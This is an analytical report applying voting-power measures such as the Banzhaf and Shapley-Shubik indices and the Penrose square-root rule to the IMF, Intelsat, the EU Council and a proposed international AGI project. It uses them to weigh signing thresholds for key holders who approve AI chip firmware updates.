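Votes without any power occur mainly in small groups. The Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has 25 members. One of them represents 17 African countries with a combined 1.40% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. The other 24 can combine in almost 17 million ways, and some of these combinations almost certainly fall short of a majority by less than 1.40% of the votes. That seat is therefore very unlikely to be powerless, though it will rarely be pivotal.

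### The IMF's 85 percent rule

The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the IMF. Most day-to-day decisions need half of the votes, and on those it has neither a veto nor sole control. But major policy decisions need 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). The other 190 members together have only 83.51%, so the United States can veto these decisions. A member needs more than 15% of the votes to do this alone, and no other member has that much.

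The 85% is a share of all votes, so, as with a signing threshold, a member that doesn't respond has the same effect as one that refuses. The rule's history shows that a government can block a decision without deciding to. In December 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors agreed on reforms that would increase the Fund's core resources and give more votes to emerging economies such as China, Brazil and Mexico. Key parts needed formal acceptance by three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. More than three years later, the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) listed approval by the US, which then had 16.75% of the votes, as essential and still missing. The reforms took effect in 2016. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of the delay to a five-year struggle between the US executive and legislative branches.

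Similarly, the governors approved another increase in resources in 2023, but by December 2025 Congress had not authorised the US part, and the package could not go ahead without it. This increase would not change any member's share of the votes, so the US would keep its veto.

The IMF could keep lending under its old rules during these delays, but chips with expiring firmware could not run as long without a renewal. If each update lasted three months, the example lifetime that Aarne and Petrie give, a five-year delay would span twenty expiry dates. A government could shut down the chips merely by failing to get its legislature to approve a signature, unless renewals had a lower threshold or the chips had a baseline ruleset to fall back on.

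Aarne and Petrie also consider whether this kind of veto might be good. AI development could have global and possibly existential consequences, so perhaps it should continue only if every major party consents. They think this would be more practical if the veto applied only to chips for AI research and development, while chips that run finished systems could revert to a baseline ruleset that doesn't allow such research. The IMF's experience complicates this argument, because a signature may be missing due to a domestic dispute even if the state doesn't object to the rule.

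A state with a veto may care more about keeping it than about its exact number of votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States has let its voting share fall over time so that new countries could join, reduced its financial commitment, and protected its veto over major decisions. Its share is only about 1.5 points above what it needs to keep that veto. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that applying the 2010 formula again would lower the US share by around 2.5 points and raise China's by more than 7. Most members would lose only some influence if their share fell by 2.5 points, but the United States would lose its veto, because it would hold about 14% and the other members could reach the required 85% without it.

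### Intelsat's 12.5 extra points

Intelsat was founded in 1964 as an international organisation to build and own a global satellite communications system. The United States had so many votes that it could have decided everything alone under a simple majority rule.

Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full treaty and list of votes. The United States had 61.0 of the 100 points, the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. Twelve other European participants shared the rest, the largest of them Italy with 2.2. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the US share at 60.1%, but the treaty's numbers add up to 100 only with 61.0. (Forethought is a research organisation, and AGI stands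 for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.)

Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more points, a total of 73.5 at the start. The United States could veto these decisions because everyone else together had only 39 points, but it needed partners to pass them.

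Canada, Australia and Japan were not enough as partners, since their combined 8.5 points left the United States 4 points short. It also needed at least one European member. Britain, France or West Germany alone would have been enough to close the gap, as would Italy and Switzerland together, with 4.2 points. The European states as a group therefore had a veto too.

For some of these decisions, such as those on the first global satellites, a budget or a launch, the veto lasted only sixty days. If members had not agreed by then, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States could go ahead with them and without Europe. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on including the three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. If the requirement had been a tenth of a point higher, Europe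 would have kept its veto. Britain, with 8.4 points, would not have been enough as the only partner.

The United States had a majority of the votes, but it could not make even ordinary decisions alone, because a meeting needed a quorum of the largest member's votes plus 8.5 points. If enough other members stayed away, the United States could not hold a valid meeting.

The treaty also allowed new members to buy in, with up to 17% of the total. Everyone else's votes shrank in proportion, so the US share could fall to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, still a majority. But Europe could have lost its joint veto on important decisions without any change to the voting rule. Once new members from outside Europe had about 4.4 points, they could have supplied the full 12.5 together with Canada, Australia and Japan.

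The treaty offers a precedent for the joint seat in the six-holder example. A participant needed 1.5 points for a place on the governing committee, but smaller participants could combine their points to send one representative. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, the US share could no longer exceed 40%.

Forethought notes that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously in practice. The thresholds may still have mattered, since members who expect to lose a vote have a reason to compromise before it, but the voting record alone can't show how much.

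### A 52 percent share in an AGI project

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international project to develop AGI, with Intelsat as his preferred model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan and includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is still useful to examine because, unlike most proposals of this kind, it gives numbers.

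The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on ownership of the project. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which roughly means that they don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy some of it, but only countries could vote.

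Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would make all of these alone, and every other country would be powerless on them however the remaining shares were distributed. MacAskill accepts this to secure US participation and allow quick decisions. He intends to constrain US power by requiring two thirds of the votes for major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that define a trained model).

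Whether two thirds would constrain the United States depends on which shares count towards the total. The following calculations, which are original to this report, assume that the 23% has no votes until a country buys it and that unsold shares don't count towards the total. The draft treaty doesn't settle how to treat unsold shares. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote before they became members, so the table shows both possibilities.

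| Which shares count towards the total | Total | US share of votes | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, including the unsold 23 | 100 | 52.0% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |
| All except the unsold 23 | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Two thirds of the 77 voting points is 51.3, so the United States, with 52, could make even the major decisions alone. It would lose that power once other countries had bought more than 1 point, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. But if companies bought the whole 23%, the voting total would stay at 77 and US control would be permanent. If only the founders' shares counted at first, other countries would have to buy more than 11 points before the United States lost sole control of major decisions.

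MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share. The omission would be serious because changes to the treaty count as major decisions, so with the unsold shares left out, the United States could rewrite the voting rule by itself. Intelsat's treaty did not allow this for the accompanying agreement on shares and finances. The governing committee had to recommend a change to that agreement, and two thirds of the participants, each counted once, then had to approve it.

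The founders' test changes the distribution of power completely. Two thirds of nine is six, so the United States would need five of the other eight founders. Take the case where the United States meets the vote-share test alone:

| | Treaty text only | With two thirds of founders |
|---|---|---|
| US absolute Banzhaf index | 100% | 93/256 = 36.3% |
| Each other founder's absolute Banzhaf index | 0% | 35/256 = 13.7% |
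| US Banzhaf share | 100% | 24.9% |
| US Shapley-Shubik index | 100% | 44.4% |

The United States is pivotal when at least five of the other eight founders agree, which happens in 93 of their 256 possible combinations. Each other founder is pivotal when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven agree, which happens in 35 of 256. The United States would have a veto because the other founders together could not reach two thirds of the votes. But any four of them could also block a decision, although they might have only a few percent of the votes. The United States has 25% of the power under the Banzhaf index and 44% under the Shapley-Shubik index, so the choice of index again matters for a holder with a veto.

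MacAskill also proposes technical safeguards that would work outside the votes. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders. Here each founder counts once, so any six of the nine could decrypt the weights and any four could block decryption. The United States would have no veto over decryption, because the other eight could do it without them. The data centres would also have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding member. If one founder could use these alone, even New Zealand could stop the project's computers.

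Intelsat's rule would have closed the gap in the draft treaty. It sets the threshold at the largest member's votes plus a fixed number of points, so the largest member can never meet it alone, no matter how many shares are unsold.

The effect of a signing threshold also depends on whether it is measured against the votes in use or the planned total. Suppose chip keys had the weights in MacAskill's plan, and only the nine founders had received their keys so far. If the threshold were two thirds of the 67 votes in use, the United States could sign updates alone with its 52 votes. If it were a fixed 67 out of the planned 100, all nine founders would have to sign, because the other eight hold only 15 votes between them. New Zealand would then have the same veto as the United States.

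## What did these indices show about the EU Council's Nice and Lisbon rules?

In the Council of the European Union, one minister from each member state votes on EU laws. The Council's first voting rule left Luxembourg powerless. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, and the Treaty of Lisbon, whose voting rule took effect in 2014, introduced rules that require a proposal to pass more than one test. Governments argued over these rules for years, and researchers calculated the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices during the debate.

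### Nice and its three tests

Under Nice, each state had a fixed number of votes, from 29 for Germany, France, Britain and Italy down to 3 for Malta. With 25 members, a proposal from the European Commission needed:

- 232 of the 321 votes, or about 72%
- a majority of the states, which meant at least 13
- states with at least 62% of the EU's population, if any member asked for this check

When the EU grew to 27 members in 2007, the requirements became 255 of 345 votes, 14 states and again 62% of the population.

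The vote test decided almost every case. *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2001) found that 2,718,774 of the about 134 million possible coalitions among 27 members have enough votes. Of these, 16 lack a majority of states and another 7 lack the required population. The two extra tests therefore remove only 23 coalitions, and they change each state's absolute Banzhaf index by less than 0.0001 percentage points. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) also found a decisiveness of 2.03% both with and without the population test.

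The high vote threshold explains this. A coalition without a majority of states has at most 13 members, and the 13 states with the most votes have 257 between them, only 2 more than they need. A coalition with enough votes fails the population test only if its opponents have more than 38% of the population but no more than 90 votes. In six of the seven cases, the opponents are Germany and two of the other three largest states, with or without Malta. Germany and two such partners have 87 votes, 4 short of what they need to block on votes alone, so almost the only effect of the population test was to give them a joint veto.

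The treaty also gave inconsistent figures for the main threshold. One page set it at 258 votes, but another set the number needed to block at 91, which implies a threshold of 255. The lower figure was eventually accepted. Although the two thresholds differ by only 3 votes, 22% more coalitions win at 255 than at 258.

### The draft Constitution and the fight over it

In 2003 a convention on the EU's future proposed a Constitution with a simpler rule. Yataganas and Tsebelis write in *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe* that the draft dropped the weighted votes and lowered the population threshold from 62% to 60%. A proposal would need a majority of states and 60% of the population. A rule with separate thresholds for states and population is called a double majority.

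Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated the Banzhaf shares for 25 members under both rules. These are some of their results:

| State | Share of population | Votes under Nice | Banzhaf share, Nice | Banzhaf share, draft Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.19% | 29 | 8.56% | 13.36% |
| France | 13.14% | 29 | 8.56% | 9.49% |
| Spain | 8.97% | 27 | 8.12% | 6.96% |
| Poland | 8.42% | 27 | 8.12% | 6.74% |
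| Netherlands | 3.57% | 13 | 4.23% | 3.65% |
| Czech Republic | 2.25% | 12 | 3.91% | 2.85% |
| Latvia | 0.51% | 4 | 1.33% | 1.87% |
| Malta | 0.09% | 3 | 1.00% | 1.64% |

The largest states gained power under Lisbon because their whole population now counted. The smallest states also gained, because the requirement for a majority of states, which had hardly mattered under Nice, now mattered often, and Malta counts as much as Germany toward that majority. The states in between lost power. Spain and Poland lost the most because Nice had given each of them nearly as many votes as Germany, though each had about half Germany's population.

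Spain and Poland refused to accept the new rule, and the Brussels summit meant to adopt the Constitution failed in December 2003. Życzkowski and Słomczyński, who both worked in Kraków, blame the failure mainly on the dispute over votes. They also calculated that the power of Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg as a group would rise from 14.9% under Nice to 31.2% under the draft. They think this explains why these four governments fought so hard for the change.

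Supporters of the draft could point out that only 3.6% of coalitions would win under Nice, against 22.5% under the draft. Leech (2001), in *Fair Reweighting of the Votes in the EU Council of Ministers*, had already concluded that the Nice threshold was too high for an effective Council. France and Germany were among the governments that later criticised the Nice rules, which they had helped to design. According to *Is the Double Majority Really Double*, the fear that Nice would paralyse the Council came largely from academic studies of voting power.

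That fear rested partly on the assumption that each state votes at random, as if tossing a coin. Under that assumption, a 27-member Council would pass 2.0% of proposals under the Nice rules. Antonakakis and colleagues put the figure at 27.5% if all states share one probability of voting yes, as in Straffin's second model. Neither figure is a forecast of how many laws will pass, because governments negotiate before they vote. Felsenthal and Machover's *Analysis of QM Rule Adopted by the Council of the European Union* (2007) suggests treating decisiveness as a rough guide to how long and difficult those negotiations will be.

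### The Lisbon rule

In June 2004 the governments agreed on a double majority of 55% of the states and 65% of the population, which was stricter than the draft Constitution's bare majority of states and 60% of the population. They kept this rule for the Treaty of Lisbon in 2007. A blocking minority must also include at least four states. Until March 2017 any member could still ask for a vote under the Nice rule.

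| Rule | Votes | States | Population | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, 25 members | 232 of 321 | 13 | 62% | 3.6% |
| Nice, 27 members | 255 of 345 | 14 | 62% | 2.0% |
| Draft Constitution, 25 members | – | 13 | 60% | 22.5% |
| Lisbon, 27 members including Britain | – | 15 | 65% | 12.9% |
| Lisbon, 27 members today | – | 15 | 65% | 13.2% |

Petróczy and Csató write the Lisbon rule as a combination of three simple ones:

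- Rule A: the supporters have at least 65% of the population.
- Rule B: at least 15 states support the proposal.
- Rule C: at least 24 states support the proposal.

A proposal passes if it meets both A and B, or if it meets C. Rule C expresses the blocking clause: if 24 of the 27 states are in favour, at most three are against, and three are too few to block. (The paper also gives a second version, in which a proposal must meet A and either B or C. This is a mistake, because 24 states would then still need 65% of the population. The correct version is B and either A or C.)

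The blocking clause stops Germany and France from vetoing a proposal with the help of just one small country. Together they have 33.75% of the population, and Denmark's 1.31% would bring them just above the 35% needed to block. But of the more than 17 million winning coalitions, only 21 win because of the clause, so most studies leave it out.

Felsenthal and Machover compared Nice and Lisbon for the 27 members of 2007. The table shows three of their measures, with the value under Nice first and the value under Lisbon second:

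| State | Absolute Banzhaf index | Banzhaf share | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.3% → 20.0% | 7.8% → 11.6% | 81% → 78% |
| France | 3.3% → 15.5% | 7.8% → 9.0% | 81% → 60% |
| Spain | 3.1% → 11.2% | 7.4% → 6.5% | 77% → 44% |
| Poland | 3.1% → 9.8% | 7.4% → 5.7% | 77% → 38% |
| Hungary | 1.5% → 4.7% | 3.7% → 2.7% | 38% → 18% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5% → 2.7% | 1.3% → 1.6% | 13% → 11% |
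| Malta | 0.4% → 2.7% | 0.9% → 1.6% | 10% → 11% |

Some measures of Poland's power rose between Nice and Lisbon, and others fell. Poland is pivotal three times as often under Lisbon because many more coalitions can win, but its share of total power fell by almost a quarter. Its power to prevent halved, since it could have stopped about three quarters of the proposals that passed under Nice but little more than a third under Lisbon. Its power to initiate, which follows from the same figures, rose from 1.6% to 5.6%.

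Felsenthal and Machover observe that people who work in EU politics care much more about blocking laws than about passing them. If so, Poland's resistance to the change made sense even though its absolute index rose. A Polish government that mainly wanted to get EU laws passed should have welcomed the change.

### Why small states accepted a rule that seemed to hurt them

All 27 governments had to agree to the Treaty of Lisbon. Varela and Prado-Dominguez (2012), in *Negotiating the Lisbon Treaty*, found it puzzling that they did, because 22 of them lost power compared with Nice, as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index. Only Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Romania gained. The losses added up to 13.89% of all power. If each government's share of power matched its share of the EU budget, the winners would have to give the losers 13.89% of the budget every year to compensate them, which is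 hardly realistic.

For the smallest states, the two indices moved in opposite directions. Luxembourg's Banzhaf share rose from 1.25% to 1.59%, while its Shapley-Shubik index fell from 1.10% to 0.76%. The difference comes mainly from the states test. Luxembourg has so few people that it is almost never pivotal in the population test, so it is usually pivotal only as the fifteenth state in favour, when exactly 14 of the other 26 support the proposal. Under the Banzhaf assumption that every state tosses a coin, this happens 14% of the time, because the number of supporters is usually close to half. The Shapley-Shubik index assumes that all states share one random probability of voting yes, which makes every number of supporters from 0 to 26 equally likely and reduces the chance of exactly 14 to 3.7%.

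Varela and Prado-Dominguez reject the prize model for the EU because the EU mostly makes regulations that affect everyone. By their version of the absolute Banzhaf measure, all 27 states gained power in the move from Nice to Lisbon, so their agreement to the change is no longer puzzling.

By the same measure, though, every state would have done better under the draft Constitution than under Lisbon. Poland's value was about four times its Nice level under the draft, but only three times under Lisbon. This leaves unexplained why governments replaced the draft with rules that were worse for all of them on this measure.

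To answer this, Varela and Prado-Dominguez use a third measure, which replaces the choice between two options with 27 possible policies along a line. The current policy and each state's preferred policy have random positions on the line. The states take turns making a single proposal, which the Council can accept or reject. The measure is how much closer, on average, the result comes to a state's preference. On this measure, every state gains from the change from the draft to Lisbon. Seven middle-sized states, including Poland and Hungary, still lose compared with Nice, but their combined loss is only 0.09% of the total gain, so the others could easily compensate them.

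This explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. Varela and Prado-Dominguez tried three measures and preferred the one that removed both puzzles, and they acknowledge having only two rule changes to test it on. Blocking power offers a simpler explanation of the second puzzle. Higher thresholds usually make it easier for a state to stop proposals, so governments that worried about being outvoted could prefer Lisbon to the draft even though they would be pivotal less often. But blocking power can't explain why they gave up Nice, since every state except Malta lost some of it in that change. Perhaps governments wanted the Council to be able to act, but worried about making it too easy to pass proposals.

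### What happens when both thresholds move

Petróczy and Csató studied how power in today's Council would change with other thresholds. They varied the population threshold from 51% to 80% and the states threshold from 11 to 20, and calculated exact Shapley-Shubik values for all 27 members under each combination. They used 2022 population figures and left out the blocking clause.

Under the current rule, Germany has 18.59% of the population and a Shapley-Shubik index of 17.87%. Poland has 8.41% of the population and 6.84% of the power. Malta has 0.12% of the population and 0.83% of the power. Twenty states have a larger share of the power than of the population, but only a quarter of EU citizens live in them.

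Germany nearly always gains power from a higher population threshold and a lower states threshold, while Malta gains from the opposite. The Netherlands and Romania, each with about 4% of the population, are hardly affected by either threshold. Poland's power doesn't change in a simple pattern and can fall when the population threshold rises. This is probably because Poland has twice the population of Romania, the next largest state, so no state of similar size can replace it in a coalition.

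A threshold can also have the opposite effect from what its designers expect. In September 2023 a French and German working group proposed requiring 60% of the states and 60% of the population, instead of 55% and 65%. With 27 members, this would raise the number of states required from 15 to 17, and decisiveness would fall from 13.2% to 8.4%. Power would also shift strongly towards small states, and a standard measure of its concentration would drop by more than two thirds. The working group had not examined these effects. No rule that requires 17 or more states, or more than 68% of the population, can match the current decisiveness.

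Lowering both thresholds together works much better. With thresholds of 61% of the population and 14 states, 20.8% of coalitions would win, and no state's index would change by more than 3.5% of its current value. Spain would lose most, falling from 9.15% to about 8.97%. With thresholds of 57% and 13 states, 30.1% of coalitions would win, and no index would change by more than 5.5%.

Even so, every rule more decisive than the current one reduces the power of either most states or the states where most people live. Some loss is unavoidable on this index because its values always add up to 100%. The absolute Banzhaf index might show most states gaining power, as it did for the change from Nice to Lisbon. Petróczy and Csató recommend repeating the study with the Banzhaf index. They also don't assume that a more decisive Council is better, since its decisions might become less stable.

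### Brexit and enlargement

Petróczy and Csató summarise several studies which found that Britain's departure mainly benefited the large remaining states. Another study they cite found that the seven most populous members can now form a blocking coalition much more easily. If another state left, the effect would be the reverse, favouring small states. Brexit lowered the number of states needed to meet the 55% threshold from 16 of 28 to 15 of 27, but with 26 members the number would still round up to 15, so a larger proportion of members would have to agree.

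If one new member joined, the states threshold would rise to 16 and power would shift from large states to small ones. Petróczy and Csató also cite a study of Montenegro, Turkey and Ukraine as possible members. Turkey's accession would matter most because of its size. The five largest current members would lose almost 20% of their voting power if it joined.

Enlargement also made the old weighted rules harder to satisfy. The Council kept its vote threshold between 70% and 74% from 1958 until Lisbon, but Antonakakis and colleagues show that decisiveness fell from 21.9% with six members to 7.8% with fifteen and 2.0% with 27.

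### From 27 ministers to six keys

The fear of paralysis under Nice doesn't apply directly to a small group of key holders. At a threshold of 74, 17% of coalitions win in the six-holder example, compared with only 2.0% in the Nice Council at roughly the same percentage threshold. The choice of voting model also matters less for the six holders. At a threshold of 67, their decisiveness is 27% if each votes by coin toss and 38% if all vote yes with the same randomly chosen probability, compared with 2.0% and 27.5% under Nice. But if more holders join, keeping the same percentage threshold would probably make updates harder to pass, as it did in the Council.

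Extra tests can matter far more in a small group. If an update needs 67 votes and the signatures of at least four of the six holders, the signature test removes two of the 17 winning coalitions: the United States and China with either the European Union or Japan.

| Holder | Times pivotal, 67 votes only | Times pivotal, 67 votes and four holders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 13 |
| China | 11 | 9 |
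| European Union, Japan (each) | 7 | 7 |
| South Korea, joint seat (each) | 3 | 5 |

The Nice tests for states and population barely changed members' voting power. In the chip-key scheme, a similar test raises the power of the two smallest key holders by two thirds, even though their votes stay the same.

A blocking clause like Lisbon's would have an even larger effect. At a threshold of 76, the United States and China each have a veto. If the agreement added a rule that no holder can block alone, any five signatures would be enough and both vetoes would disappear. The number of winning coalitions would rise from 8 to 10. The United States and China would each still be pivotal 8 times, so their absolute Banzhaf index would stay at 25%, but their power to prevent would fall from 100% to 80%. The European Union would also be pivotal 8 times, up from 6, giving it as much power as either of them.

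Lowering both thresholds together may not work as smoothly with so few holders. Changing the rule from 67 votes and four holders to 60 votes and three holders raises decisiveness from 23% to 36%, but South Korea and the joint seat each see their Banzhaf share fall from 10.9% to 5.8%. The three-holder requirement also becomes redundant, because no two holders together have 60 votes. A small change in a threshold affects thousands of coalitions among 27 states of many different sizes, and the effects mostly balance out, but it affects only a handful among six holders. Negotiators would have to count those coalitions again for every version of the rule.

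Rounding also matters more. With six holders, a 55% requirement means four must agree, which is two thirds. Four would still be enough with seven holders, but eight would require five. The agreement would be clearer if it stated the required number of holders and how that number changes when someone joins or leaves.

The population test is the hardest part of the Lisbon rule to copy for chip keys. The EU updates its population figures every year, and governments rarely dispute them. The closest equivalent might be each key holder's share of the world's AI computing power, but that can change quickly, and holders would have a reason to misreport it if it determined their power over the rules.

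## Would the Penrose square-root rule suit a small group of key holders?

The population test in the Lisbon rule gives a state with four times as many people four times the weight. Penrose thought it should have only twice the power, because voting power must grow with the square root of population to give citizens of every state the same influence. Życzkowski and Słomczyński developed this idea into a full proposal for the EU Council, where it works almost perfectly in theory. It works much less well with five or six key holders, especially if one of them is China.

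### A citizen's chance of deciding the result

Penrose imagined voting in two stages. The citizens of each country first settle its position by majority vote, and the country then casts all its votes for that position. A citizen's vote decides the final result only if it decides the national vote and the country is pivotal in the second stage. The citizen's influence is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

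Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, derive the first probability. Suppose a country has *N* voters, an odd number, and each tosses a coin. One voter decides the result only if the other *N* − 1 split exactly in half. Writing *N* − 1 as 2*j*, the chance of this is:

P = (2j)! / (j! × j!) × (1/2)²ʲ ≈ √(2 / πN)

The approximation is good even for small groups. With 5 voters, the exact chance that a given voter casts the deciding vote is 37.5%, and the formula gives 35.7%. With 101 voters, both are about 8%.

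South Korea has about 52 million people and China about 1,410 million. If everyone voted, a South Korean would decide a national vote about once in 9,000 cases and a Chinese citizen about once in 47,000. This chance falls with the square root of the population, so although China has 27 times as many people, each citizen's chance is only 5.2 times smaller. China therefore needs 5.2 times South Korea's power for citizens of both countries to have equal influence. If it had 27 times the power, each Chinese citizen would have 5.2 times as much influence as each South Korean.

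A second argument, which they credit to the political philosopher Peter Morriss, concerns how many people a government effectively represents. If 30 million Italians support a proposal and 29 million oppose it, Italy's minister votes yes on behalf of all 59 million, but their preferences cancel out except for a margin of 1 million. If each of N people decides by tossing a coin, the average margin is √(2N/π), which again grows with the square root of population.

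They illustrate this with an invented union of seven states. Three have 1 million people each, three have 16 million each and one has 49 million. A narrow majority in the largest state and two thirds of people in the three smallest support a proposal, but three quarters of people in the middle-sized states oppose it. Only 39% of all citizens support it. It would still pass a double majority with both thresholds at one half, because four of the seven states, with 52% of the population, support it. With square-root weights of 1, 4 and 7, the supporting states have 10 of 22 votes and the proposal fails.

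No system of this kind always follows the majority of citizens. In an example from Życzkowski and Słomczyński's earlier paper, the citizens of a state of 36 million support a proposal by 19 million to 17 million, and all 4 million citizens of a second state oppose it. The larger state wins under square-root weights too, by 6 votes to 2, although 21 million of the 40 million citizens oppose the proposal.

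### The Jagiellonian Compromise

The square-root rule says how much power each state should have, but a treaty can only set weights and a threshold. In 2004 Życzkowski and Słomczyński gave each EU member a weight proportional to the square root of its population and calculated the Banzhaf shares at many thresholds. Raising the threshold reduced the large states' shares and increased the small ones'. At about 62%, the share of each of the 25 members almost exactly matched its weight:

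| State | Weight | Banzhaf share at 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.37% | 10.36% |
| France | 8.81% | 8.82% |
| Poland | 7.05% | 7.06% |
| Czech Republic | 3.64% | 3.64% |
| Malta | 0.72% | 0.72% |

Polish journalists named the proposal the Jagiellonian Compromise, after its authors' university. A coalition has to pass only one test, and 16.6% of coalitions would win, far more than under the Treaty of Nice. For 27 members the best threshold falls to about 61.5%. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, report that the Polish government put the plan to the Brussels summit in 2007 and that the other leaders chose the double majority instead. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, list the World Federalist Movement, the International Genetics Federation and several other associations as users of square-root voting.

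Two formulas give the matching threshold without a search. Here *w* stands for each holder's weight as a fraction of the total, and *n* for the number of holders:

From the weights: q = ½ × (1 + √Σw²)

From the number of holders: q = ½ + 1/√(πn)

The first formula assumes that the total weight of the yes votes follows a bell curve. If every holder votes by coin toss, the total averages one half and has a standard deviation of ½√Σw², so the formula puts the threshold one standard deviation above the average. As before, a holder is pivotal when the others' total falls short of the threshold by no more than the holder's own weight. The middle of that range is the same distance above the others' average for every holder, so the chance of landing in the range is almost proportional to the holder's weight. The error depends on how sharply the curve bends there, and it is nearly zero because a bell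 curve changes from bending downward to bending upward one standard deviation from its centre.

The second formula averages the first over all possible ways of dividing a population among *n* states. It is less exact, but its threshold stays the same when populations change. For the EU with 27 members, the first formula gives a threshold of 61.6% and the second gives 60.9%.

Both formulas become less reliable as the group shrinks. When Życzkowski and Słomczyński tested random unions by computer, the best threshold averaged 60.6% for 26 states and 65.5% for 10. The second formula gives 61.1% and 67.8%, so its error grows from 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

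Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, explain that the bell curve is a poor approximation with few voters, and that for it to work well, every weight must be small compared with √Σw². In the EU with 25 members, Germany's weight was 10% and √Σw² was 24%. They also found that with the first formula's threshold, the differences between the states' Banzhaf shares and their square-root targets add up to 0.06 percentage points for 27 members, but 9.1 points for the six founding members of the European Economic Community.

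### Five holders and one very large population

The calculations below cover five of the six holders and omit the joint seat, which has no fixed membership. They are original to this report and use rounded populations.

| Holder | Population (millions) | Square-root weight | Banzhaf share at 75.5% | Banzhaf share at 61.5% | Banzhaf share at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,410 | 39.3% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
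| European Union | 450 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| United States | 340 | 19.3% | 22.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Japan | 123 | 11.6% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| South Korea | 52 | 7.6% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Differences from the weights, added up | | | 13.0 points | 29.3 points | 11.8 points |

The first formula gives a threshold of 75.5% and the second gives 75.2%. Both produce the same six winning coalitions: all five holders, any four that include China, and China with the European Union and the United States. China is pivotal in all six, the European Union and the United States in four each, and Japan and South Korea in two each.

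The members' voting power matches their weights poorly. South Korea has as much power as Japan with less than half its population, and China's share of power is 6 percentage points below its weight. A threshold of 60% gives a closer match, although the formula is supposed to find the best threshold. China's weight of 39% is too close to √Σw², which is 51% here, for the formula to work well.

China also has a veto at a threshold of 75.5%, since the other four key holders have only 60.7% of the votes between them. Copying the EU's 61.5% threshold would keep that veto and make the distribution of power much worse. At 60%, the other four have just enough votes to pass an update without China.

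Rounding can matter just as much. At a threshold of 61.5%, China and the European Union can pass an update together because they have 61.53% of the votes. If the treaty rounded all weights to whole numbers, the two would have 39 + 22 = 61 and fall short. China's Banzhaf share would drop from 52% to 45%, and Japan's and South Korea's would each almost double to 9%.

Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, found the same problem in two invented four-country unions, with weights of about 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%. In the first, rounding the weights to the nearest tenth of a percentage point moved the best threshold from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, and doubled the remaining mismatch between power and weight. In the second, rounding halved the mismatch. Both changes occurred because rounding reversed the order by weight of a single pair of almost equal coalitions.

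The United States would probably reject any of these versions, because it would have half of China's votes and no veto. It would get a veto only if the threshold were above 80.7%, and the European Union would then have one too. At 81%, China, the European Union and the United States would each have 27% of the power, so the large differences in their populations would no longer matter.

The square-root rule also gives states more votes in total if they stay separate. If the European Union held one key, its weight would be based on the square root of 450 million, about 21,000. If its members held separate keys, their square roots would add up to about 90,000, giving them more than four times as many votes. A joint seat for smaller states has the same drawback, since its members would have more votes in total if each held its own key.

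However, the square-root rule could work well within a joint seat. If twenty smaller states shared the seat and none was much larger than the rest, they could use square-root weights and a threshold of about 63% to decide the seat's vote.

### Do citizens vote like tossed coins?

The square-root rule depends on citizens deciding independently. If 1.41 billion people each chose yes or no by tossing a coin, the average margin would be about 30,000 people, or 0.002% of the population. Real opinions are almost never that evenly balanced, because people in the same country share news, leaders and interests.

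Suppose instead that the typical margin is 10% of the population in every country. The margin would then be 141 million people in China and about 5 million in South Korea, a ratio of 27 to 1, and weights should be proportional to population. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) reaches this result for a model in which a shared bias pushes all of a country's voters in the same direction. The paper measures how far the council's vote departs from the vote of all citizens. If countries vote independently, each country's best weight depends on its expected margin.

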